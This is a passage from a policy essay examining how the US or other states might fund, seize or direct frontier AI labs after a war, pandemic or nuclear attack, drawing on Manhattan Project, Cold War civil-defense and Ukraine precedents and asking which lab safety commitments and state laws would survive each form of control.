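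| Geneva steelworks, Utah | $200 million | U.S. Steel | U.S. Steel bought it in 1946 for $47.5 million |
| Aircraft engine plant, Chicago | $175 million | Chrysler | The government leased it to the carmaker Tucker and later to Ford |
| Synthetic rubber plants | $700 million | Rubber, oil and chemical companies | Private companies bought most of them in 1955 |

The Manhattan Project spent about 4 percent of its money on Los Alamos and more than 80 percent on the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge. An AI project would probably divide its money similarly, since data centers cost far more than even very well-paid researchers. The scientists at Los Alamos tested a bomb 27 months after the laboratory opened, which shows that a new government laboratory can work quickly when the country's best scientists want to join it. After a catastrophe, some of the best AI researchers might be out of work and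 willing to join. But a new laboratory would still have to buy, order or seize a model to start from, or spend many months catching up.

A contractor formed by merging the labs could start with their existing models and teams. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their rocket businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance, with the Pentagon's support. It launched the Pentagon's satellites very reliably but became expensive, and the Pentagon had no alternative for its most important launches until it certified SpaceX in 2015. If the government merged the AI labs and the new company was slow or careless, it might have to wait just as long for a competitor. The labs' owners would also have to agree on what each lab was worth without a market price for their shares, and four sets of managers would want to run the merged company.

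A single project would also be easier to attack. Aschenbrenner wants to move the core team to one secure location, which would make spying harder but could let an enemy destroy the program with one strike. The Manhattan Project's sites were far apart, and no enemy could easily reach them. In a war with a nuclear-armed country, the government would have good reason to keep the researchers and copies of the model weights in several places.

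Government-owned data centers would suit a financial collapse best, because the government could buy the machines of bankrupt cloud companies cheaply and hire the labs to use them. It could also finish half-built data centers that lenders had abandoned. The labs would keep their staff, and the government could choose a different operator when a contract ended. The Energy Department already owns most of its national laboratories and hires contractors to run them. A wartime project therefore seems most likely to be a mixture, with the state owning some of the computers and one or two existing labs doing most of the research. If OpenAI had gone through bankruptcy by then, the company that bought its weights with Treasury money could become one of those labs.

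Before starting its own AGI project, a state should consider what will happen to the project after the emergency. Kim gives the example of the dam and explosives plants that President Wilson began at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, during the First World War. Henry Ford offered to take them over in 1921, but Congress rejected his terms. The site later became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company that Congress created only in 1933, 15 years after the war ended.

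AI chips would be nearly obsolete after 15 years, so a government that waited that long would have little left to sell except the buildings and their power connections. If it sold quickly, it could change who controlled the industry. Alcoa made nearly all of America's aluminum before World War II and ran most of the government's aluminum plants during it. Afterward the government sold most of those plants to Reynolds and Kaiser, which gave Alcoa serious domestic competition. A government could sell its data centers to new AI companies instead of the companies that had run them for the state.

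The project's weights would raise a harder question, because the government could keep them secret and still let the operator leave with everything its engineers had learned. After 1945 Congress kept plutonium and enriched uranium under government ownership, and it did not let companies own reactors until 1954. Aschenbrenner expects a similar division, in which the state reserves the military uses of AI and companies develop civilian ones once the danger has passed. But the companies would need to agree on this before joining, since they would have little power to demand it later.

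### Could the government afford it?

OpenAI plans to spend $856 billion on computing from 2026 to 2030, or about $171 billion a year. Anthropic's bills come to $451.6 billion over the 51 months to the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year. Together that is about $277 billion a year, compared with a US defense budget of about $1 trillion.

The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion over more than three years, or about 0.9 percent of one year's national output. The same share of today's output would be about $275 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic plan to spend that much every year. Their customers now cover part of that cost, but a secret state project would have no customers.

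A government project could be smaller than what OpenAI and Anthropic plan. If OpenAI, like Anthropic, uses about two-thirds of its computing for training and research, the two labs would spend roughly $185 billion a year on that work. One combined program might cut that in half by ending duplicate work. The remaining $90 billion or so would still be nearly half of the federal research budget.

A project that used existing chips would be far cheaper. Renting a million AI chips at $2 an hour each would cost the government about $17.5 billion a year. A staff of 3,000 at an average cost of $500,000 would add $1.5 billion, for a total of $19 billion. If the government already owned the data centers, it could save most of the rent. It would still pay for wages, repairs and about $1 billion a year of electricity (1.4 kilowatts per chip at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour).

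The table compares the two programs with federal revenue, which was about $5.2 trillion in fiscal year 2025. The falls in revenue are only illustrative.

| Fall in federal revenue | Revenue left | Cost of the two labs' plans | Cost of a million existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.2 trillion | 5.3% of revenue | 0.4% |
| 20% | $4.2 trillion | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| 50% | $2.6 trillion | 11% | 0.7% |
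| 80% | $1.0 trillion | 27% | 1.8% |

In peacetime the government could pay even for the larger program if Congress wanted it badly enough. After losing half its revenue, it would have to find 11 percent of what remained while it also fought a war, fed refugees and rebuilt power stations. It already spends about $7 trillion a year, so a revenue of $2.6 trillion would leave it far short before it bought a single chip. The smaller program would remain affordable in every row, at least in dollars. (In the last row, electricity and spare parts might be impossible to buy at any price.)

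A government can borrow instead of taxing, as the United States did for more than half of its spending in the Second World War. But federal debt held by the public was less than half of annual output in 1941 and is about equal to it today. If investors refused to lend, the Federal Reserve could buy the bonds with new money. The government could then pay wages and electricity bills, but prices would rise. Belfield points out that an allied project would spread the debt over several governments, which lenders might prefer. This advantage would shrink if the same war had damaged the allies' economies.

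These sums leave out payment to the labs' owners. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues for seizing the AI companies and jokingly suggests a token payment to their owners, but American courts would require fair compensation. The government could avoid most of that cost by hiring the labs instead of buying them.

Congress would also have to approve the money. Most of its members didn't know about the Manhattan Project, whose spending was small enough to hide in the war budget, but $277 billion a year would be too much to hide. The incoming Congress isn't well organized to supervise such a program. Lau and colleagues report that some future House committee leaders are lobbying against a special committee on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. An attack on American cities would probably end that dispute quickly, but a pandemic might not.

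A large state project therefore makes the most financial sense in a serious war that leaves the American economy mostly intact. If the economy collapses, the government could probably afford only a small project using surviving machines, and it might use them to run and adapt existing models instead of trying to build AGI.

### How China can direct its labs without owning them

China's government already has most of the powers that an American state project would need, without having bought its leading private AI companies. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, the standing committee of the national legislature can order a mobilization. Officials can then give companies military production tasks and requisition their equipment and buildings, with compensation for losses. If the country is in immediate danger, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can start mobilizing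 without waiting for that order, while reporting to the legislature. A Chinese company has no realistic chance of stopping the government in court, which American steel companies managed to do in 1952.

State money gives officials influence before any mobilization. In 2024 China set up the third round of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and in 2025 it started an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan. State-owned telephone companies run many of the country's data centers, and state-owned banks provide much of its credit. If a private Chinese lab lost its investors in a war, officials could tell a bank to lend to it and a telephone company to supply it with computers. The lab would survive as a company, but it would depend on the state for nearly everything.

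The Communist Party also has a presence inside companies. Chinese law requires companies to let party members form branches, though some branches have little influence over business decisions. In 2021 a state-backed fund took a 1 percent stake and one of three board seats in a subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The government can also discipline a company from outside. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start, and then made it restructure its business. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, later gave up control. Managers of an AI lab would remember that case if an official asked them for a model.

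These powers let officials tell a lab which customers to serve, but they can't make its researchers come up with good ideas. Several ministries and local governments may also want different things from the same company. A formal project might still appeal to Beijing if chips became so scarce that it wanted one lab to have most of them.

China might start a national AGI project without any visible change of ownership. U.S. intelligence agencies would have to look at where chips and engineers were going, and they could easily miss a project or see one that didn't exist. After a catastrophe, with fewer reliable reports from China, officials might assume the worst. Clayton has said "the risk of not being first is high", and a president who believed China had secretly combined its labs would be under pressure to combine America's.

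China's example also weakens the case for US government ownership, because it suggests a government can direct a national program through orders, credit and computing power while the companies stay private. The United States could copy part of this with rated orders, loans and government-owned data centers. But an American lab can sue, complain to the press or refuse a contract, as Anthropic did, and its engineers can resign in protest. A president who wanted Beijing's degree of control might therefore see a formal state project as the only way to get it.

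## What if the catastrophe weakens the state as well?

A government can take over a lab only if it can pay the people who work there, get orders to them and punish anyone who ignores those orders. A nuclear attack could leave Washington unable to do much of that. American officials planned for this case from the 1950s onward, and their plans show what they expected to happen to private companies. The officials had banks, factories and railroads in mind, so applying their plans to AI labs is an inference.

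### Plans for business after a nuclear attack

The Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization's *Federal Emergency Plan D-Minus* (1959) describes one of the worst cases officials were willing to plan for. A surprise Soviet attack has killed or fatally injured 48 million Americans and injured 12 million more. Washington is in ruins, and many senior officials are dead or wounded. The president still works from a relocated office, but departments struggle to direct their field offices. The monetary system has collapsed in the bombed areas, and people are bartering and looting.

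Even then, the planners wanted to restore banking and credit, and they saw requisition as a fallback for urgent programs that couldn't get supplies any other way. They drafted separate directives for requisitioning property and seizing plants, and a War Resources Act to authorize both. The draft act also covered control of employment, which a government would need if it wanted to stop a lab's engineers from leaving. If waiting for Congress would endanger the country, the president was to rely on his own constitutional powers. The Supreme Court had rejected Truman's claim to such powers in the steel mills case seven years earlier, but two of the justices who voted against him had left open the possibility that a president could use them in a worse emergency.

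The Treasury planned to keep the banks open. The head of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas sent the banks in his district a regulation that would take effect immediately after an attack (Irons, 1961). It would let depositors move money only to pay war or reconstruction costs, living expenses, taxes, wages or existing debts. Banks could make new loans for the same purposes, except to pay old debts. Under such rules, Anthropic could use its cash to pay its staff and its existing computing bills, but could pay for a new computing contract only if the contract was vital to the war effort.

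The suppliers' claims would survive too. Irons enclosed with the regulation a 1960 plan from the Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization, which ruled out a general pause on old debts. The plan was meant to keep the undamaged parts of the country running as a "going concern", with ordinary money and ordinary companies. The planners rejected barter and what they called "police" rule of an economy without money. A related plan would have insured the producers of designated goods against financial loss. If AI had been designated, a lab could have received a public guarantee without giving up any shares.

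The same planners admitted that Washington couldn't run most of this at first. States, cities and regional federal offices would control prices and ration goods until the national government recovered. A lab in an undamaged state might have to deal with a governor or a regional official long before it heard from the president. A national freeze would cover prices and wages. According to Clinton St. Quarterly (1985), only products intended for the military would be exempt. That would give a lab another reason to work for the armed forces.

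The Federal Reserve was ready to lend on very loose terms. Lefkowitz's *A well-regulated apocalypse* describes a secret code of emergency regulations from 1965. Under it, the regional Reserve banks were to worry less about security and paperwork than about what banks obviously needed. Borrowers could even pledge assets they couldn't reach, so a bank that had lent against chips in a contaminated data center could perhaps have raised cash against them. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City also advised banks to borrow against their government bonds instead of selling them in a bad market, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Corporate Civil Defense*. That would support the price of government debt, in which a lab might keep its savings.

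*Executive Order 11490* (1969) assigned emergency planning to the federal departments and agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, had to prepare to close the exchanges and freeze share prices, and to set up national records for establishing who owned what. Under a freeze, a lab's shares would keep their last price on paper, and its owners would surely cite that price if the government later took the company. But the lab couldn't raise money by selling shares that nobody could trade freely.

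The order gave officials no authority to carry out their plans. They needed a statute or a further order from the president to do that. Ronald Reagan replaced the original order with another in 1988, as the *Executive Order 12656 Synopsis* notes, so its details now matter mainly as evidence of how officials thought.

### Who would own the ruins?

*Executive Order 11490* also required the Treasury to plan how the country would share its war losses. Gary Robbins, a Treasury planner, and his colleagues tried to work this out during a 1980 exercise inside a hollowed-out mountain in Virginia. They assumed that an attack had destroyed $2 trillion of property and that 90 percent of the owners and their lenders were also in the destroyed area, which left $200 billion in losses to compensate.

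Robbins wanted to protect the surviving banks, which would fail if the owners of destroyed buildings stopped paying their mortgages. The government would therefore buy the destroyed property, take over the mortgages and pay them off over time. It would get the titles so that it could sell the land later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly. An owner without a mortgage would receive installments and could use them to rebuild. Robbins wouldn't have compensated owners for lost Rembrandts, because they add little to production.

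A modern version would help the lenders behind AI much more than the labs. Suppose a bomb destroys a data center with $10 billion of loans against it. The government would owe the lenders $10 billion and would own a damaged site with a power connection. The lab that rented the machines would get nothing because it owned nothing there, though it might no longer have to pay rent. The public would take on the AI industry's loss without gaining control of any models.

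### The secret drafts

Presidents also keep draft orders ready to sign in an emergency. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) reconstructs part of a review of these drafts under George W. Bush. At least one draft concerned the wartime power over wire communications, which might cover the networks inside data centers. The records suggest that the administration added three more drafts on the subject.

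There were 56 presidential emergency action documents in 2017. Earlier ones included a general warrant to search for and seize people and property, according to the Brennan Center. If a president signed something similar today, officials could use it to enter a lab and copy its weights without first finding a statute that authorized the search. The Constitution forbids general warrants, but a court might not be open to block one. Nobody has leaked or declassified any of the drafts, so outsiders can't tell whether one of them covers AI.

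Companies made their own plans for a nuclear attack. *Banking After the Big One* (Harper's, 1988) prints part of a manual that Citicorp, a large New York bank, gave its officers. If an attack cut them off from headquarters, the senior officer in each area was to use good judgment to protect employees, shareholders and depositors. A lab that lost its San Francisco office would need a similar rule, because someone in another city might have to decide whether to give a general a copy of the model weights.

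### Would production recover before the stocks ran out?

Most of these plans assumed that enough of the economy would survive to be worth managing. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a congressional research agency, examined that assumption in 1979 at the request of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. OTA's *The Effects of Nuclear War* describes the period after a large attack as a race to restore production before survivors run out of stocks of food, fuel and tools. If new production matches what they use in time, the economy becomes viable. Otherwise consumption falls, which lowers production further, and the economy could sink to something like that of the Middle Ages.

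Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has stocks equal to four months of its needs and that production has fallen to 40 percent of needs. If production rises by 5 percentage points a month, it meets needs after a year, by which time the country has used 3.9 months of stocks. If it rises by 2.5 points a month, the stocks run out in the eighth month, with production still below 60 percent of needs. Physics Today quotes the study's warning that the damage if stocks run out before production recovers "could be as devastating as the damage from the actual explosions".

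OTA was much less confident than the earlier planners that private ownership would keep working. Ownership of some assets would be so confused that people would hesitate to invest in them or even repair them. A weak government probably couldn't find out what had survived, because people who feared confiscation would hide what they had. The government might also have to force people with houses to take in families without them. State ownership would not solve these problems, since OTA expected that Soviet production would also fall before it rose.

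Running a large data center would make the race harder to win in the short term, because it uses power, fuel and spare parts and produces no food. Powering it would be justified only if its models sped up recovery more than the same electricity would in a water plant or a flour mill. Training a new model could hardly meet that test, but running an existing one might, because survivors would badly need advice after the heavy losses OTA expected among doctors, scientists and managers.

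### Ukraine's bargains with technology companies

Ukraine has fought a major war since 2022 with a government that still works but depends on foreign companies for some essential services. On February 26, 2022, two days after Russia's full invasion began, Ukraine's digital minister publicly asked Elon Musk for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The first terminals arrived two days later, and Ukrainian forces came to use tens of thousands of terminals to communicate and direct drones.

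SpaceX had considerable power in this relationship. In September 2022 it told the Pentagon that it couldn't keep paying for the service and asked for almost $400 million for the next year. Musk publicly dropped the demand, but by June 2023 the Pentagon had a contract to pay for part of the service. Poland has also paid for many of the subscriptions. Musk confirmed in 2023 that he had refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, which no Ukrainian official could order him to do.

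Cloud companies helped protect the government's records. A week before the invasion, Ukraine's parliament changed the law to let officials store data abroad. Amazon sent portable storage devices and had moved more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) by the end of 2022. Microsoft provided free cloud services and valued its total support through 2023 at more than $400 million. Storing data abroad proved useful early in the war, when a Russian missile hit a government data center.

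Ukraine's government seized five industrial companies that November. It could send officials to an oil company or an engine factory, but SpaceX's satellites and most of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud servers were out of its reach, and only those companies' engineers could keep them working. So Ukraine bargained with the three companies as much because they were abroad as because the state was stretched. Its dealings with them are a better guide to how Britain would deal with an American lab than to how the US government would.

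The companies could also afford to be generous because the war had not damaged their home markets. Microsoft's American customers kept paying, and the American and Polish governments covered part of Starlink's cost. A lab in a devastated United States would have no such support unless foreign governments or customers provided it.

### How the catastrophes would differ

Like the earlier comparison of catastrophes, this one rests on inference.

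| Catastrophe | Can the state pay? | Can it enforce orders? | What AI would compete with | Likeliest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional great-power war | Yes, mostly by borrowing | Yes | Weapons and intelligence work, for chips | Rated orders, with seizure as a threat |
| Severe pandemic | Yes | Slowly, because officials are ill too | Hospitals, power stations and food supply, for workers | Contracts, and protection for essential staff |
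| Limited nuclear strike | Yes, with new money and price controls | Yes, outside the damaged areas | Rescue and repair work, for power and fuel | Compulsory orders, perhaps a short seizure |
| Large nuclear war | Hardly, except with food or ration cards | Only in some places | Food, water and medicine | Local control of a few machines |

A severe pandemic would cause a shortage of healthy workers. A big data center may need only a hundred or so workers on site, so a small outbreak could close it. In March 2020 New York's electricity grid operator housed 37 control-room workers at its two control centers to keep them from catching Covid. A cloud company could do the same, but with a much deadlier disease its workers would want vaccines, protective equipment and food for their families. The government would probably control these supplies and could offer them in return for computing time, which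 would be easier than finding healthy officials to run a lab. The government would also want the models for medical research, so the labs' researchers would be valuable to it.

A limited nuclear strike would leave the government powerful but desperate. OTA studied an attack by ten missiles on American oil refineries and concluded that the economy could recover, but that restoring the fuel supply would take years. After such an attack, Washington could still collect taxes, print money and send soldiers. Judges would be very reluctant to block it, and most of the public would probably support harsh measures. The government would also want AI immediately to plan repairs, ration fuel and watch for another attack. A lab that objected to military uses of its models would be in a worse position here than in any of the other cases.

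After a large nuclear war, AI would be a low priority. *D-Minus* lists the most urgent uses of electricity as refrigeration, hospitals, water systems and mass feeding, and it predicts long, sharp cuts in power to undamaged factories. The 1965 regulations ranked the cargo that could enter attacked areas, putting military and civil defense shipments first, then food and medical supplies. Computer equipment would come last unless officials gave it an emergency rating. A data center with 100,000 chips uses about 140 megawatts, as much as roughly 115,000 American homes, so an official who had to restore a city's water supply would probably switch the data center off.

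A few machines might keep running. A server with eight AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, which a small generator can supply, and it can run a capable model for many users at once. A hospital that had lost most of its doctors would find one useful, despite the model's mistakes. However, the hospital wouldn't need OpenAI or Anthropic if somebody nearby already had a copy of a model whose weights anyone can download.

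### Would the companies have the upper hand?

A cloud company relies on things that the government normally provides or protects, even when its undamaged data centers, skilled staff and billions in the bank make it look stronger than a government working out of a bunker.

Electricity would run short first. Most data centers store no more than a few days' worth of diesel. A site with 100,000 chips would burn about 235,000 gallons a day, or 26 tanker trucks' worth, assuming a generator produces 14 kilowatt-hours per gallon. After an attack, whoever controlled the fuel and the roads could decide whether the site ran. A data center beside its own power station would be in a better position, but a gas-fired station needs a working pipeline, and a regional official could redirect the power to homes.

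Spare parts would be a slower problem. Meta reported in 2024 that faulty chips and chip memory had interrupted a training run on about 16,000 chips roughly 200 times in 54 days. If every fault had ruined a chip, about 8 percent would have failed in a year, and half would still be working after eight years. A restart or repair fixes some faults, so the chips might last longer. Pumps, switches and transformers would be more worrying, since a large transformer could take more than two years to arrive even in peacetime.

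A company could hire guards, but if the banks had failed, it would have to pay them in food, fuel or shelter. The guards might keep looters out, but they would be little use against an army unit. If the company asked the army for protection, the local commander would gain control of the building without signing a seizure order, and he might be more interested in the generators than in the models.

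If the courts stopped working, the independent labs would suffer most. Anthropic's cash consists of claims on banks and the US Treasury, and it gets most of its computing power through contracts with companies that have the machines. If nobody could enforce those contracts, a cloud company's local staff could give the chips to someone else and keep using the copy of Claude already on them. Google would be safer because it owns its data centers and employs the people inside them, but it would still need the local authorities to leave it alone.

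Companies would therefore have the most bargaining power when the state was short of people and expertise but could still supply electricity, protect buildings and enforce contracts. A severe pandemic comes closest to these conditions. A company with data centers abroad might also do well after a large nuclear war if the host country escaped the fighting, but it would then depend on that country's government.

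## Which safety commitments would survive each kind of state control?

A change of control over a lab would also change who decides on its safety commitments, the promises and duties that limit how it trains, tests and releases models. Managers can quickly rewrite some of these commitments. Others depend on who elects the board, on a customer's agreement or on a legislature.

### Policies the labs write themselves

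Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI policy research group GovAI. Anthropic originally promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026.

The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), makes more modest promises. Anthropic will keep its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. It will publish a risk report every three to six months and pursue public safety goals it calls "not hard commitments". It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

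Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models in two situations. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or has helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safety measures are as good as theirs.

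The first of these promises could matter soon. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. If a war then came, OpenAI ran out of money and nobody else could get chips, Anthropic could end up far ahead. It would have to hold back a model just when the armed forces most wanted it. But it would also know less about Chinese labs than it does now, so its managers could honestly decide that they had no clear evidence of a lead.

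The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version before the day it takes effect, and it issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Anthropic has always been free to revise the policy, as Karnofsky (2026), who led the February rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

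A lab can also do more than its framework requires. On November 30, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company can presumably end the pause whenever it chooses.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or hacking until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A "Critical" model needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI may relax these requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change and stay more protective than that developer. OpenAI's leaders make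 these decisions, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee.

Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level can be generally released only after a corporate body accepts its safety case, a written argument that the risk is low enough. Google can revise the framework at any time.

GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. It also thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it wouldn't follow. A war would test that second view, because managers under pressure to release a model could say that China had already released a worse one.

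### Who elects the board

Anthropic's structure is harder to change than its policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, but it can choose a majority of directors willing to do so, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

The founders hold 50.1 percent of the ordinary vote through a single share. A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four people can control the result. Issuing more shares doesn't reduce the founders' power (UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*). thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Preserving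 the trust would therefore not guarantee that Anthropic kept its safety policy.

A nuclear strike on San Francisco could change who controls Anthropic without any decision by the federal government. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the special share. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders are gone and their share has lapsed. The trust would then hold the most power in the company, if enough trustees survived to act.

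The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove OpenAI's directors. The foundation's safety committee can stop a release even if the Preparedness Framework would allow it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that the directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security questions. OpenAI would therefore probably have to get those officials' consent or fight them in court to undo the arrangement.

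OpenAI's history shows how money can defeat such powers. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and employees who held shares, he was back and two of the three directors who had fired him had resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

### Contracts and pledges

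A usage restriction binds customers because they agreed to it. The lab can waive it at any time, and a large customer can refuse to sign, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's policy requires its safety officer to review major contracts, but the officer couldn't turn down a compulsory order.

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House accord of September 2026 with President Trump. Each company promises internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to supervise the work, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies also promise to ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases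 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). No government body appoints the auditors, and the companies can choose different testing methods (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). A signatory that ignored the accord would risk bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger, but in a war the president might ask it to move faster.

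Anthropic has also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. A separate review by METR suggests what they could see. METR studied unreleased models' test scores, interviewed researchers and concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic then redacted much of the report, partly to keep competitors from learning how to go faster. Outside evaluators therefore depend on the company for access and permission to publish.

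### Statutes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protect employees who warn of serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

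Only California's legislature or a conflicting federal law can remove these duties, but a company can rewrite the framework that the law requires it to follow. It must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The framework can also be separate from the company's best-known safety policy, as it is at Anthropic, which wrote a different document to comply with the law. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, calls that document weaker than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and says it has no binding rules for models that the company uses internally. If he is right, California enforces less than Anthropic has promised.

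New York's RAISE Act, which largely follows California's law, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

The European Union's AI Act has heavier penalties. Companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace. But the act doesn't cover AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

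Congress may add a federal law, the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A revised draft would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, Lau and colleagues report. In a war, the Commerce Department would also be rationing chips for the armed forces, so the secretary might hesitate to stop a model the Pentagon was waiting for.

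### The commitments under four kinds of state control

No court has decided most of these points, so the table is largely inference from the texts above and from older cases.

| Commitment | Rated orders | Rescue with public shares | Seizure | State AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Still covers other customers | Lasts until the board changes it, but a new company can start afresh | The government's administrator decides | Applies only if the contract includes it |
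| Public risk reports | Continue, with gaps for military work | Continue | Stop for classified work | Mostly secret |
| Trust, founders' share or foundation | Unchanged | Survives a share purchase, but not a sale of the business | Keeps its votes but no longer controls the lab | Has no say over the project |
| Usage restrictions | In dispute for the government, unchanged for others | The Treasury can bargain for changes | End for the government's own use | The state sets the rules |
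| State laws | Apply unless they conflict with a federal contract | Apply | Mostly don't bind the government | May bind contractors |
| EU AI Act | Applies to models sold in Europe | Applies to models sold in Europe | Applies to models sold in Europe, if the EU can enforce it | Doesn't cover purely military systems |
| White House accord and outside evaluators | Continue, but evaluators need clearance for military work | Continue, and the Treasury could make them compulsory | The administrator decides | Depend on the government inviting evaluators |

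Rated orders would leave most commitments formally in place. They might not even violate Anthropic's safety framework, which already exempts some trusted users from its filters. The Pentagon could probably qualify for that exemption, but Anthropic still couldn't see what the Pentagon was doing with Claude.

The policy also has a gap that would matter more in a war. Anthropic's risk reports cover its public models and some that it uses internally, but it's unclear whether they would cover a model supplied only to the Pentagon. SB 53 reaches further, because a company "deploys" a model under that law by making it available to any third party for use. Anthropic would therefore have to publish some information about a new military model, though it could leave out anything that might harm national security.

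A compulsory order could still override the California law. SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and the federal government, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activities. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act also protects companies that comply with an order from penalties as well as damages. A lab that skipped a safety report to comply with an order would therefore have several defenses if California sued.

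### Would state law bind a federal operator?

A state generally can't regulate the federal government unless Congress clearly allows it. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that Kentucky couldn't make federal facilities obtain its air pollution permits, even though Congress had told those facilities to meet state pollution standards. Congress changed the law the following year. If federal officials ran a seized lab themselves, California probably couldn't fine them for failing to publish a safety framework.

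The railroad seizure is a closer precedent. The 1918 act that set its terms kept states' health and safety rules in force except where they affected the movement of troops, war materials or government supplies. North Dakota then tried to enforce its own freight rates on federally run trains, and in 1919 the Supreme Court ruled for the federal government. A similar law for AI could keep California's rules in force for a lab's commercial work and suspend them for military work. The two kinds of work would be hard to separate, because the same model might serve both.

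The seizure power in the Selective Service Act has a narrower exception, which keeps state and federal rules on health, safety and employment standards in force for a seized plant's workers. A court might count SB 53's protection for whistleblowers as an employment standard. Engineers could then still warn the state about a dangerous model, at least if the warning contained nothing secret. The exception wouldn't keep the duty to publish a framework in force, because that duty protects the public rather than workers.

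A private contractor has less protection from state law than the government does, because states can often apply general laws to federal contractors as long as they don't single them out. In 2022 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for workers at the Hanford nuclear site to claim compensation, because the law applied only to federal contract work there. SB 53 applies to developers whether or not they work for the government, so California could argue that it binds a lab operating federal data centers. The lab would reply that complying would interfere with a federal program. During a war, a judge would probably accept the lab's argument for the project's military models and reject it for the lab's public ones.

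Congress or the agency in charge could avoid this dispute by writing safety rules into the operator's contract, as the Energy Department already does for its national laboratories. A state project could adopt Anthropic's filters or OpenAI's capability thresholds in the same way, but the agency that wrote the rules could waive them. For example, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before use. The deputy defense secretary can waive those reviews for urgent military need.

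### Do the trustees keep their votes after a rescue?

If the Treasury bought new Anthropic shares, the trust would keep its votes. Even with 80 percent of the ordinary shares, the Treasury would have only about 40 percent of the vote on general matters, so the founders could outvote it, and it would have no power to choose the trust's directors.

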